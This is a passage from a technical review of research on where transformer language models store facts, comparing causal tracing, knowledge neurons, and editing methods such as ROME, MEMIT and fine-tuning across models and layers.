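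Finally, attention extracts the answer. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention block's output at the last token had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward blocks.

This last step is more than copying. When attention produced the answer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's vector, so the attention block must have selected it from many candidates. Part of the mapping from subject to answer seems to be in the attention weights. The researchers multiplied each head's value and output matrices and used the token vectors to read the product as a map from input tokens to output tokens. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the right answer among its top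 ten outputs for a token of the subject's name.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that reading vectors through the readout is only an approximation, particularly in early layers. Wikipedia overlap also measures related words rather than correct facts. Still, the account fits the tracing results well and shows why "facts are in the MLPs" is too simple even for GPT-2.

### Do knowledge neurons contain knowledge?

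In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. In BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, they found one hidden unit for the singular determiners "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". They found the plural unit for every combination they tested of "these" or "those" with a noun. The grammar units were as localised as those for facts and in the same upper layers.

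Suppressing the plural unit lowered the probability of plural words in general, including "both" and "several". But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but appears more often with plural nouns. The unit seems to track which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The effects were also small, with suppression changing the model's choice between the grammatical and the ungrammatical word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, the paper cites earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark.

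They also questioned causal tracing. They no longer saw the division between early feed-forward blocks and late attention when they traced grammar, or when they traced many individual facts. ROME's edits also failed two new tests. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that sent people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They concluded that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

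Changing a handful of units rarely alters the model's answer, so it is reasonable to doubt that those units contain the fact. The failed edits are weaker evidence about storage. A phone book sorted by name stores phone numbers, even though it doesn't help you find out whose number you have. A model could likewise store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" in its feed-forward weights in a form that works in only one direction. The critique is therefore mainly a reason not to call what is stored knowledge, and less a reason to doubt that it is stored in the feed-forward blocks.

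### Facts at other tokens and in attention

Causal tracing corrupts the subject, so it finds states that carry information about the subject. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) corrupted the relation instead, for example "is a citizen of" in a prompt about the footballer Marco Reus. In GPT-2 XL, the effects were concentrated at the last relation token. Some effect is expected there because it is also the end of the prompt, but the feed-forward blocks were already active at this token in early layers and stayed active until the middle-late layers. Over the same layers, tokens related to the relation, such as country names, became more prominent in the residual stream. Blocking the feed-forward blocks reduced this increase more than blocking attention did.

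This finding is consistent with facts being stored in the feed-forward blocks, but it means that those blocks also contribute at positions other than the subject's name. It is also relevant to the drawback of ROME described earlier, that an edit takes effect no matter which relation follows the subject's name. When the researchers changed Reus's citizenship to Britain, the model's answers about his wife and other relationships also shifted towards Britain.

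In principle, attention can store facts too. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) trained small transformers on artificial facts, one for each combination of a subject and a relation. The models recalled every fact as long as the total number of attention and feed-forward parameters grew in proportion to the number of facts, and either kind of parameter could substitute for the other. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) proved bounds on how much an attention layer can store, and found that specific facts were hard to locate even in hand-built examples.

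The architecture therefore doesn't require facts to be stored in feed-forward blocks. However, these blocks contain most of the weights, so if training stores facts in whatever weights are available, most facts would end up there for that reason alone.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are now old, and the pattern may not hold in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model knew. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward outputs at the last subject token had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had large effects.

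They then severed each kind of block in the layers where its effect was most concentrated and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, the Qwen models depend on feed-forward blocks about as much as the others do. But a third test, which set the outputs of five consecutive blocks to zero, again showed that early attention plays a large role in Qwen. Choe and colleagues trust the third test more because information can flow around a severed attention block, and they conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention.

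It is not clear that this follows, because names usually consist of several tokens, and attention has to combine them before a feed-forward block can recognise the subject. Without early attention, the vector at "Needle" would contain nothing about "Space", and recall would fail even if every fact were in the feed-forward weights. The same problem affects *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which traced 1,000 prompts in Qwen2.5-7B. It found feed-forward effects in the middle layers at the last subject token, and attention effects in roughly the first five layers at the middle and last subject tokens. The paper interprets the attention effects as storage and edits both kinds of block, but we would also expect early effects in the middle of a name if attention were assembling the name.

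*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, including LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. All four showed the early feed-forward effect at the last subject token and the late attention effect where the answer appears. Qwen and Dream also showed a smaller effect in early attention. Dream may have inherited this from Qwen, since its training started from Qwen's weights. The DeepSeek models similarly resemble the models they were built on.

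The most serious recent challenge concerns which layers retrieve a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied 2,000 facts in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the vectors at "Angela Merkel" and still get "German". Across the facts, this layer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. They then looked for a minimal set of layers up to that point by passing the name's vectors through only some layers and filling the others with vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates.

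Recall usually needed several layers, though often not all of them. In Qwen, 78.6% of these minimal paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama. When the researchers let the path end later, they found a different set of layers that worked for about 80% of facts in both models. They call it simplistic and misleading to view specific MLP layers as storing facts.

That conclusion seems right if "specific" means a single layer for each fact. The experiment passes vectors through whole transformer blocks, so it does not separate the contributions of the feed-forward and attention halves of a layer. Hochman and colleagues also note that the model may not use the alternative paths in normal operation. Freezing the name's vectors does not stop later blocks from processing the other tokens, so "German" need not be fully present in the name's vectors by layer 5.

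This would fit Popovič and Färber's (2026) summary of recent research in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, in which several mechanisms at the subject, relation and last tokens add up to the answer. In their own experiment, they trained simple classifiers to identify which of five relations a sentence expressed, using vectors from just before the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, classifiers that used the contributions of individual attention heads were 91.1% accurate, against 85.9% for those that used the feed-forward state. These results show where the relation is easiest to read, which may not be where the model stores facts about it.

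All of this may transfer imperfectly to Qwen3.5-0.8B, where only a quarter of the blocks use full attention.

### Outputs, weights and the down-projection

There is strong evidence that recall depends on feed-forward outputs. Experiments that restore, sever or cancel these outputs all support this, in models from several families. Researchers disagree about how much the attention layers also contribute.

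The weights of these blocks probably do contain facts, but the evidence for this is less direct. A feed-forward block processes one token at a time, so its output depends only on the vector it receives and its own weights. If "Marvel" is absent from the vector for "Iron Man" before a series of these blocks, present after them, and gone when we cancel them, their weights are the most likely source. Cancelling ten feed-forward blocks at once causes a lot of general damage, although cancelling ten attention blocks worsened the same measure much less.

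*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) tests weights more directly by transplanting selected ones from a fine-tuned model into the original. It found two routes by which models retrieve facts learned in fine-tuning. One enriches the representation of the first entity in the sentence, much as in the three-step account. The other works at the last token and depends on the attention output projection and the feed-forward blocks in the final layers. So at least some facts involve both kinds of writing matrix. However, models may store facts from fine-tuning differently from those they learned in their original training.

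The claim about the down-projection in particular has little support. Tracing, severing and cancelling treat the feed-forward block as a unit, so they cannot distinguish between its matrices. The question of which matrix stores a fact may also have no definite answer. Suppose that one hidden unit fires on "Space Needle" and its column points towards "Seattle", while another fires on "Eiffel Tower" and its column points towards "Paris". If we swap the two columns of the down-projection, the model associates the Space Needle with Paris. Swapping the units' rows in both the gate and the up-projection instead gives exactly the same block output as the column swap, for every input. The association therefore lies in the pairing of rows with columns rather than in either alone.

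Real facts involve many units, but the same point applies. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) built MLPs by hand from an encoder and a decoder. The number of facts these MLPs could store scaled with parameter count in the same way as in trained MLPs. This result is consistent with storage that involves the whole block, though it doesn't prove that trained models work the same way.

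ROME's success shows that a down-projection can take a new fact while the other matrices stay fixed, but not that the old fact was stored there. *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-forward Layers* (2024) compared training the first feed-forward matrix with training the second (the down-projection) on several editing and fine-tuning tasks, and generally got better results from the first.

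## Does locating a fact tell you where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores single internal states, to help choose the layers for ROME and MEMIT. They averaged the tracing results over many facts and edited the region with the strongest effects. This assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. If so, a fact that traces to layer 18 should be easier to edit at layer 18 than a fact that traces to layer 5.

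In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction one fact at a time, and it failed.

### Comparing tracing with edit success

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many of them had their strongest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, the layers MEMIT edits in this model (blocks 3 to 8 when counting from zero), for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The study then used ROME to edit each fact at nine of the 28 layers, one layer at a time, and compared the tracing effect at each edited layer with how well the edit worked there.

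- **Tracing effect** is the share of the right answer's original probability that comes back after restoring the feed-forward outputs of five adjacent layers, centred on the layer in question.
- **Rewrite score** is the increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase. An edit that raises "Paris" from 2% to 51% scores 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5.

At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

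The 94.7% is mostly evidence against using ROME in the last block. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so nearly all the variance must come from the difference between that layer and the rest. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the average score at layer 28 was close to zero. We would expect this because ROME edits at the subject's name, and a change made there in the last block cannot reach the end of the prompt. An edit keyed to the prompt's final token would not have this problem.

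Almost all the other edits succeeded, which also left little variation for tracing to predict. Measures that vary more are therefore a fairer test. For generalisation to rewordings, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. The average of edit success, generalisation and locality had a slightly negative relationship with the tracing effect at most layers. Results were similar with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE, and when facts were located by setting feed-forward outputs to zero. Even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing did not predict where ROME would work. Tracing is therefore still a poor guide to which layer to edit, although the headline comparison makes it look worse than it is.

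### Changing the editing task

Tracing restores an old fact, whereas a standard edit inserts a new one, so perhaps we should not expect them to agree. Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks that resemble tracing more closely. The table shows how much of the variance in rewrite score was explained when they fine-tuned five adjacent layers and limited how much any weight could change.

| Task | What the edit should do | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
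|---|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | make a false answer likely | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Tracing reversal | give the answer that the model gives when the name is corrupted | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Fact erasure | make the right answer unlikely | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Fact amplification | make the right answer more likely | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact forcing | give the right answer even though the name is corrupted | 63.4% | 66.6% |

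Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same corrupted input and target as tracing. The gain reached 3.2 percentage points, the largest for any task and method, but was only 0.3 points with ROME. Fact forcing also has little practical use, and even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer works better than choosing the layer by tracing.

The erasure result is surprising, since knowing where a fact is should help with removing it. However, the experiment measured erasure by how unlikely the right answer became on the original prompt and its rewordings. It did not test whether retraining would bring the fact back.

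Tracing pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. So for ROME, tracing seems to be a better guide to the token than to the layer.

### How an edit can override a fact

The residual stream is a sum, so an edit can change the model's answer without removing the contributions that produced the old one. Suppose the unedited model scores "Seattle" 6 points above "Paris" at the end of the Space Needle prompt. If an edit ends up adding 10 points to "Paris", then "Paris" scores 4 points higher than "Seattle", even if all the contributions that favoured "Seattle" are still there.

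A writing matrix can do this whether or not its own weights helped produce "Seattle". The new signal only has to enter the stream early enough for later blocks to carry it to the prediction. ROME replaces the edited block's output for that name, so whatever that block contributed to the old answer can disappear, but it leaves the other blocks' weights unchanged.

Hase and colleagues suggest much the same explanation: many layers could store a fact, and some of them happen to store it. They note that this is odd, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. ROME's gradient search probably explains why edits can work at many layers anyway. It runs through all the later blocks, so it finds a different vector for each depth, suited to what those blocks do with it.

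### Reversing thousands of edits with one mask

If an edit only overrides the old fact, disabling the edit should bring the old fact back. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* using a mask, a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the mask entry by entry sets some weights to zero and keeps the rest.

For ROME, they made 3,000 separate edits to each model and trained a single mask to work on all 3,000 edited matrices. The training objective had three parts:

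- The old answer should become more likely than the new one.
- The mask should remove at most about 10% of the weights.
- The model's predictions should stay close to those of the unedited model.

The MEMIT experiment inserted 1,000 facts in one batch and trained a mask on only one of the edited layers. The masks were then applied to edits of facts not used in training.

| Model | ROME: weights removed | ROME: edits reversed | MEMIT: weights removed | MEMIT: edits reversed |
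|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 4.5% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 8.8% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 7.9% | 70% |

An edit counts as reversed if the old answer is again more likely than the new one. Without the mask, at most 7.2% of edits met this criterion, and usually under 2% did. In GPT-2 XL, the ROME mask also restored the unedited model's top prediction in 77% of cases. It reversed 77% of edits for ten kinds of relation absent from the training data, though only 59% for Llama.

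One mask cannot contain the original answers to thousands of facts that it was never trained on, which is strong evidence that the edits left those answers in the model. It is less surprising that a mask can disable an edit, since zeroing the 30% of weights that an edit had changed most also reversed over 90% of edits. The trained mask also shows that largely the same positions matter for very different facts.

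To find out how the edits take effect, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each block adds to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited block's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, a factor of 35. Later attention blocks then added much more to the new answer's score than they normally add to the old answer's, while later feed-forward blocks added similar amounts to both. In Llama, the edited block's contribution grew only modestly, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. Applying the mask removed these increases in both models.

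Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits "hijack" attention, meaning that later heads attend too much to the amplified signal, which keeps the model from retrieving the old fact. Their measurements do not fully establish this, because an attention block can also add more to an answer when the vector its heads copy from the subject is stronger, even if they attend to the subject no more than usual. Geva and colleagues found that attention already carries facts from the subject to the end of the prompt in unedited models, so a normal amount of attention to an unusually strong signal could produce much of the same pattern. Both effects may occur, since Holmov and colleagues cite other work that found excessive attention scores on edited subjects.

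They also ran ROME with the mask in place, and edit success dropped from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the masked weights are necessary for editing. But 38% of edits still worked, and removing a tenth of a matrix might make it harder to edit whichever weights are removed, so a random mask of the same size would be a useful control.

### Edits that use a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a more specific reason why a successful edit is weak evidence of storage, and it applies directly to the down-projection. They study a kind of patching in which researchers copy only an internal state's component along a chosen direction from one prompt to another. If copying that component changes the answer, the change does not by itself show that the model uses the direction to represent the fact.

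Their toy network shows what can go wrong. It takes a number `x`, computes three hidden activations `(x, 0, x)`, and outputs

`0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3`

which is just `x`. The third unit does all the work. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

If we run the network on `x` = 1 and replace the component of its hidden activations along (1, 1, 0) with the one from a run on `x` = 5, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had changed the input to 5. The third unit stays the same, though. The output changes because the patch activates the dormant unit, using the difference in the disconnected unit between the two runs.

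A down-projection's input is wider than its output, so some input directions have no effect on the output. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, which leaves at least 2,304 independent directions of this kind. In Qwen3.5-0.8B there are at least 2,560. These directions can still carry information about the prompt, and editing the matrix can make its output depend on that information.

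Researchers used gradient search to find directions in a feed-forward block's activations that could make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect vanished when they removed the part of each direction that the down-projection maps to zero. Copying the block's entire activation vector from a prompt about the Colosseum also had a negligible effect, which suggests that the block was not supplying the answer.

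ROME's rank-one edit has almost the same form as a one-direction patch. Both add a fixed vector to the block's output, multiplied by a number that depends linearly on the activations. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found interventions along a single direction that closely matched the edits in layers 20 to 35. When they again removed the part of each direction that the down-projection maps to zero, the rewrite scores all fell below 0.001. They offer an explanation for the results of Hase and colleagues, which is that a rank-one edit can create a new pathway through a block that had nothing to do with the fact.

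They don't regard this as a fault in ROME, since an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

#### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the test that Makelov and colleagues use to identify an illusion. The test removes the part of a direction that the next matrix ignores and checks whether the effect survives. It can reject even the direction that the network uses, which in the toy network is the third unit. Patching that unit from `x` = 5 into `x` = 1 gives the correct output of 5. When the ignored part of its direction is removed, the output is only 1.8, so 80% of the effect is gone.

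Wu and colleagues also consider some of the evidence from real models weak. In one experiment, GPT-2 Small had to track the order of two names, and patching a direction in a feed-forward block changed its choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect was still large for one block when several contribute, because the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average.

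The objection shows that a large ignored component is not enough to call a direction illusory. It is weaker against the argument about editing, which only requires that such pathways exist. The best evidence that they do is another experiment on the name task. Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so finding such a direction cannot be evidence that the block stores that information.

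*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains more generally why learned patches can be misleading. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an internal state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. Training a patch to maximize its effect selects such parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, patching a trained direction just before the readout moved the model's answer about a movie review three times as far as replacing the entire state did.

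Across fourteen models, training the direction to match a target effect, instead of maximising the effect, removed most of the excess. Inside the network, directions trained for a large effect also changed the output at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. These experiments tested patches, so they do not directly measure ROME. But ROME also searches for a vector that makes the new answer as likely as possible, so we should be similarly cautious about drawing conclusions about the original model from its success.

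### Random locations can work as well

A simple way to check whether a location is special is to test whether edits elsewhere work equally well. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier research had used probes, simple classifiers trained on the heads' outputs, to select 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. Adding a fixed vector at each of those heads made the model's answers more truthful.

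The same procedure worked much worse on random sets of 16 heads, which at first made the selected heads look special. But the procedure computes the vectors from the same activations that the probes use, so it may produce poor vectors for the other heads.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could for each set, using pairs of true and false answers. The edits were rank-one changes to the attention output projections, restricted to the chosen heads. Editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as editing all of them, and so did editing many of the random sets. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked just as well, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

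So a weak editing method can make a location look special when it isn't. The experiment covers only one model, one behaviour and attention heads, so it does not directly test facts in feed-forward blocks. The selected heads still had a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. The "single-head" edits are also less local than the name suggests, because they could respond to the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer and were restricted only in where they wrote. Location still matters, because if 5 of 24 heads work, the other 19 do not work as well. The experiment still undermines the inference that a model stores something at a location because editing there works.

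### Removing a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localisation does help if it identifies the right mechanism and if we test edits more severely. They distinguish two ways of choosing what to edit:

- **Output tracing**, which includes causal tracing, looks for components that strongly affect the final answer. They suspect that it favours the components that extract an answer and put it into the requested form.
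- **Fact lookup** looks for the feed-forward blocks that add the fact to the subject's representation in the first place.

For a set of facts about which sport an athlete plays, the lookup blocks were found by training probes on each layer to predict the sport, then choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so the components that write the answer directly were identified first, followed by the feed-forward blocks that affect the answer through those components.

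"Mechanistic Unlearning" used gradient training to change which sport Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. It compared choosing the weights to train by lookup, by output tracing and at random, with the same number of trainable weights each time. It then tried to recover the old facts from the edited models.

On multiple-choice questions, a format absent from the edit's training, models with edited lookup blocks chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models with any other choice of components edited. The researchers also retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup blocks. Probes help explain the difference. After edits based on output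 tracing, the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly, so those edits had mostly changed how the model used the fact.

The advantage did not always appear. For example, most choices of components did about equally well at changing the sport of every basketball player. The retraining test was uninformative for CounterFact, because retraining recovered hardly anything whichever components had been edited. Finding the lookup blocks also took manual analysis for each dataset.

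Guo and colleagues present these results as qualifying those of Hase and colleagues, and the two sets of results are compatible. Both groups found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. They disagree about whether a better guide exists, partly because they measured success differently. Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit changed an answer's probability on the original prompt and on rewordings, and an override can change both. Guo and colleagues tested whether an edit made the fact hard to recover, which an override usually won't do.

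### Which goals need localisation?

We can override a fact without knowing where the model stores it. The edit has to be at a token and depth where the activations identify the subject and later blocks can still carry the new signal to the answer. Many layers meet these conditions. Trying an edit at several of them is a better way to choose a layer than tracing where the fact is stored.

Localisation probably matters for erasing a fact, because any intact copy may be recoverable. This is most important when removing dangerous knowledge from a model whose weights are public, since anyone can retrain it. Localisation also matters for ordinary corrections if the new answer has to hold in formats that the person making the edit did not anticipate. There is less evidence about erasing facts than about overriding them, and it comes mainly from the athletes experiment.

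A rank-one edit to a single down-projection is therefore a reasonable way to override a fact but a poor way to erase it. Hochman and colleagues found that models can often retrieve the same fact through different sets of layers, so erasing it would probably require changes in several places. Even when Guo and colleagues trained whole groups of feed-forward blocks, including the gate and up-projections, retraining brought back about a fifth of what they had tried to remove.

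## What happens when different matrices and depths are edited under the same conditions?

The most direct way to compare layers is to try the same edit at each of them. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, training 1,000 facts into LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and repeating the training at 460 locations. Other studies compare fewer locations but include matrices that this one left out.

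### One training method at 460 locations

Yang and colleagues used gradient training, which works on any matrix, so they could edit every location the same way. They attribute fine-tuning's poor reputation as an editing method to the order of training. Editing studies usually trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next without returning to earlier ones. After LLaMA-3-8B was trained this way on 1,000 zsRE facts, it gave the new answer for 96% of the last fifth of the facts but only 51% of the first fifth. Cycling through all the facts several times, as in normal training, gave 97% to 99% for every fifth. Training on several facts at a time also did less damage to the model's other abilities.

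They then applied the improved procedure to five choices in every layer:

- the down-projection
- the up-projection
- the whole feed-forward block
- all the attention matrices
- the entire layer

This makes 160 runs each for LLaMA and Mistral, which have 32 layers, and 140 for Qwen, which has 28. They measured edit success, generalisation and capability, which is the average score on school maths problems, multiple-choice exam questions and German–English translation. The edit success test is fairly strict because the model has to write out the whole answer itself.

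Training almost any matrix in almost any layer brought edit success close to 100%. Success dipped at a few layers for the larger choices, while the down-projection was the most stable. The paper treats the high success across locations as a sign that knowledge is widely distributed, but it may only be another case where an edit can override a fact from many places.

Generalisation varied much more. Editing entire layers or whole feed-forward blocks generalised better than editing single matrices. Depth had a similar effect in all three models. Generalisation was highest around layers 3 to 8, fell in the middle layers, rose again by a smaller amount around layers 20 to 25, and then declined towards the end.

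Capability followed a similar curve over depth, but the later peak was higher. Training single matrices also gave better capability results than training larger parts of a layer. So training a large part of an early layer is the better choice when rewordings matter most, and training one feed-forward matrix in a later layer is better when the model's other abilities matter most.

The up-projection did about as well as the down-projection on these measures, which is unsurprising because the down-projection's algebraic advantage matters only for edits calculated with a formula.

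Yang and colleagues prioritised capability when choosing one location per model, partly because more varied training text can improve generalisation later. They then tested these locations with 3,000 zsRE facts, this time averaging capability over five tasks.

| Model | Chosen location | Position | Edit success | Generalisation | Capability after (before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | down-projection, layer 22 | 23rd of 32 | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 (57.3) |
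| Mistral-7B | entire layer 23 | 24th of 32 | 98.9% | 49.6% | 42.7 (44.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | down-projection, layer 6 | 7th of 28 | 98.9% | 74.4% | 59.1 (58.5) |

The best competing method reached 67% edit success on LLaMA, 40% on Mistral and 55% on Qwen.

### What the Mistral result means

The paper's general advice is to train the down-projection of a later layer, but only LLaMA's best location fits this. Qwen's was the down-projection of an early layer, and Mistral's was all the matrices in a later layer.

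Mistral is the more important exception. An entire layer ranked first there, even though the selection favoured capability, which single matrices usually preserve better. The down-projection is therefore not the best choice in every model. But this is weak evidence against using it as a default, since Yang and colleagues report that a later down-projection remained highly effective in models where it was not optimal.

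None of the three chosen locations is in the last block. Nine blocks follow layer 22 in LLaMA, and eight follow layer 23 in Mistral. The study therefore supports editing later layers, but not the last one, where generalisation was already declining.

The advice also worked on a model outside the original comparison. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks, plus one that all tokens share. Training the shared block's down-projection in layer 20 on 1,000 facts from another dataset gave 96.3% edit success and 40.7% generalisation, while capability fell from 47.1 to 45.6. The experiment tested no other location, so it does not show that this one is better.

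In larger Qwen models, the exact depth of the edit made little difference. Yang and colleagues edited each model at layer 6 and at the layer whose relative depth matched that of layer 6 in the 7B model. In the 80-layer Qwen2.5-72B, the matching layer was layer 19. Edit success there was about 99% at both layers, and generalisation was 65.3% at layer 6 and 68.3% at layer 19. In the 14B model, generalisation was slightly better at layer 6, at 78.8% against 77.9% at the matching layer.

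Other editing methods were much more sensitive to the same choice. RLEdit, which trains a separate network to predict weight changes, had 8.9% edit success on the 14B model when it edited the same layer numbers as in the 7B model, and 30.5% when it edited layers at the same relative depths. For UltraEdit, which calculates its changes with linear algebra, the figures were 12.5% and 34.2%. A layer that gives poor results with one method may therefore work better with another.

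### How much depends on the training details

Changing the training procedure could alter the results considerably even when the edit location stayed the same. The researchers repeated their experiments in LlamaFactory, a standard fine-tuning library that averages the training loss over tokens instead of over examples. Mistral's generalisation rose from 49.6% to 71.4% on zsRE, and LLaMA's rose from 33.2% to 71.5% on CounterFact. The researchers attribute the differences to low-level details such as how the loss is averaged.

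Adding short, unrelated passages before the training prompts had a similar effect. On CounterFact, it raised Qwen's generalisation from 11.8% to 44.9% with edits to the same down-projection. CounterFact's test prompts also begin with unrelated text in this setup, so this training suits them particularly well.

Mistral's low generalisation in the table is therefore weak evidence about the location chosen for editing it. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two papers that edit different matrices could come entirely from differences in training.

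Why not train the entire model? The same experiments included this comparison on 3,000 zsRE facts:

| Model | Generalisation, chosen location | Generalisation, all weights | Capability, chosen location | Capability, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 79.1% | 87.6% | 56.0 | 40.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.4% | 87.4% | 41.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.7% | 84.7% | 60.8 | 59.1 |

Yang and colleagues describe full training as too destructive to be practical. That is clearly right for LLaMA and Mistral, but the results for Qwen are mixed. On zsRE, Qwen's capability after full training was slightly above its original score of 58.5, while on CounterFact it fell to 53.5. The benefit of restricting an edit to a small part of the model seems to depend on the model and the data.

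### ROME against an attention edit

Meng and colleagues compared two ways of editing GPT-2 XL much earlier, in an appendix to the ROME paper. ROME changes a down-projection in the middle of the model. AttnEdit fine-tunes the query, key and value projections of every head in layer 33, where causal tracing had found the strongest attention effects. They limited each weight's change to 0.001 to avoid affecting unrelated facts.

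Both methods could make the model complete the original prompt with the new answer, but AttnEdit generally failed on rewordings and other indirect prompts, where ROME succeeded. For example, after an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, both models wrote that the tower was in Rome. But when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, the AttnEdit model called it a symbol of France, while the ROME model called it the symbol of Rome. The ROME model also placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica.

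Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of recall. However, the two edits differed in depth as well as in matrix, and only ROME used a formula, an averaged key and a vector optimised over several contexts.

The constrained fine-tuning baseline from the same paper is a better control for the editing method. It changed a down-projection and still generalised poorly, so AttnEdit did not necessarily fail because it edited attention.

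AttnEdit also left out the attention output projection, which is the more interesting competitor because the ROME formula applies to it unchanged.

### Adding the attention output projection

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PMET*, applied the formula to both writing matrices. For each fact, the PMET method, a variant of MEMIT, searches for two changes at the last token of the subject's name, one to the attention output and one to the feed-forward output. The attention change helps the search find a good solution, but PMET then discards it and calculates new weights from the feed-forward change alone.

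Li and colleagues discarded it based on an experiment with 1,209 factual prompts in GPT-J. They compared the vector at the last token with the output of each attention and feed-forward block at that token. After layer 15, the feed-forward outputs settled into a fairly stable direction, while the attention outputs kept changing. They infer that attention mostly stores general patterns for extracting knowledge, which a new fact shouldn't alter. This evidence is fairly indirect, since a block's output can change from layer to layer whether or not its weights contain facts.

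Their ablation is more informative. They made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J with the standard method, then repeated them while also updating the attention output projections. In a third version, they again edited only the down-projections, but divided the desired change among the blocks as MEMIT does.

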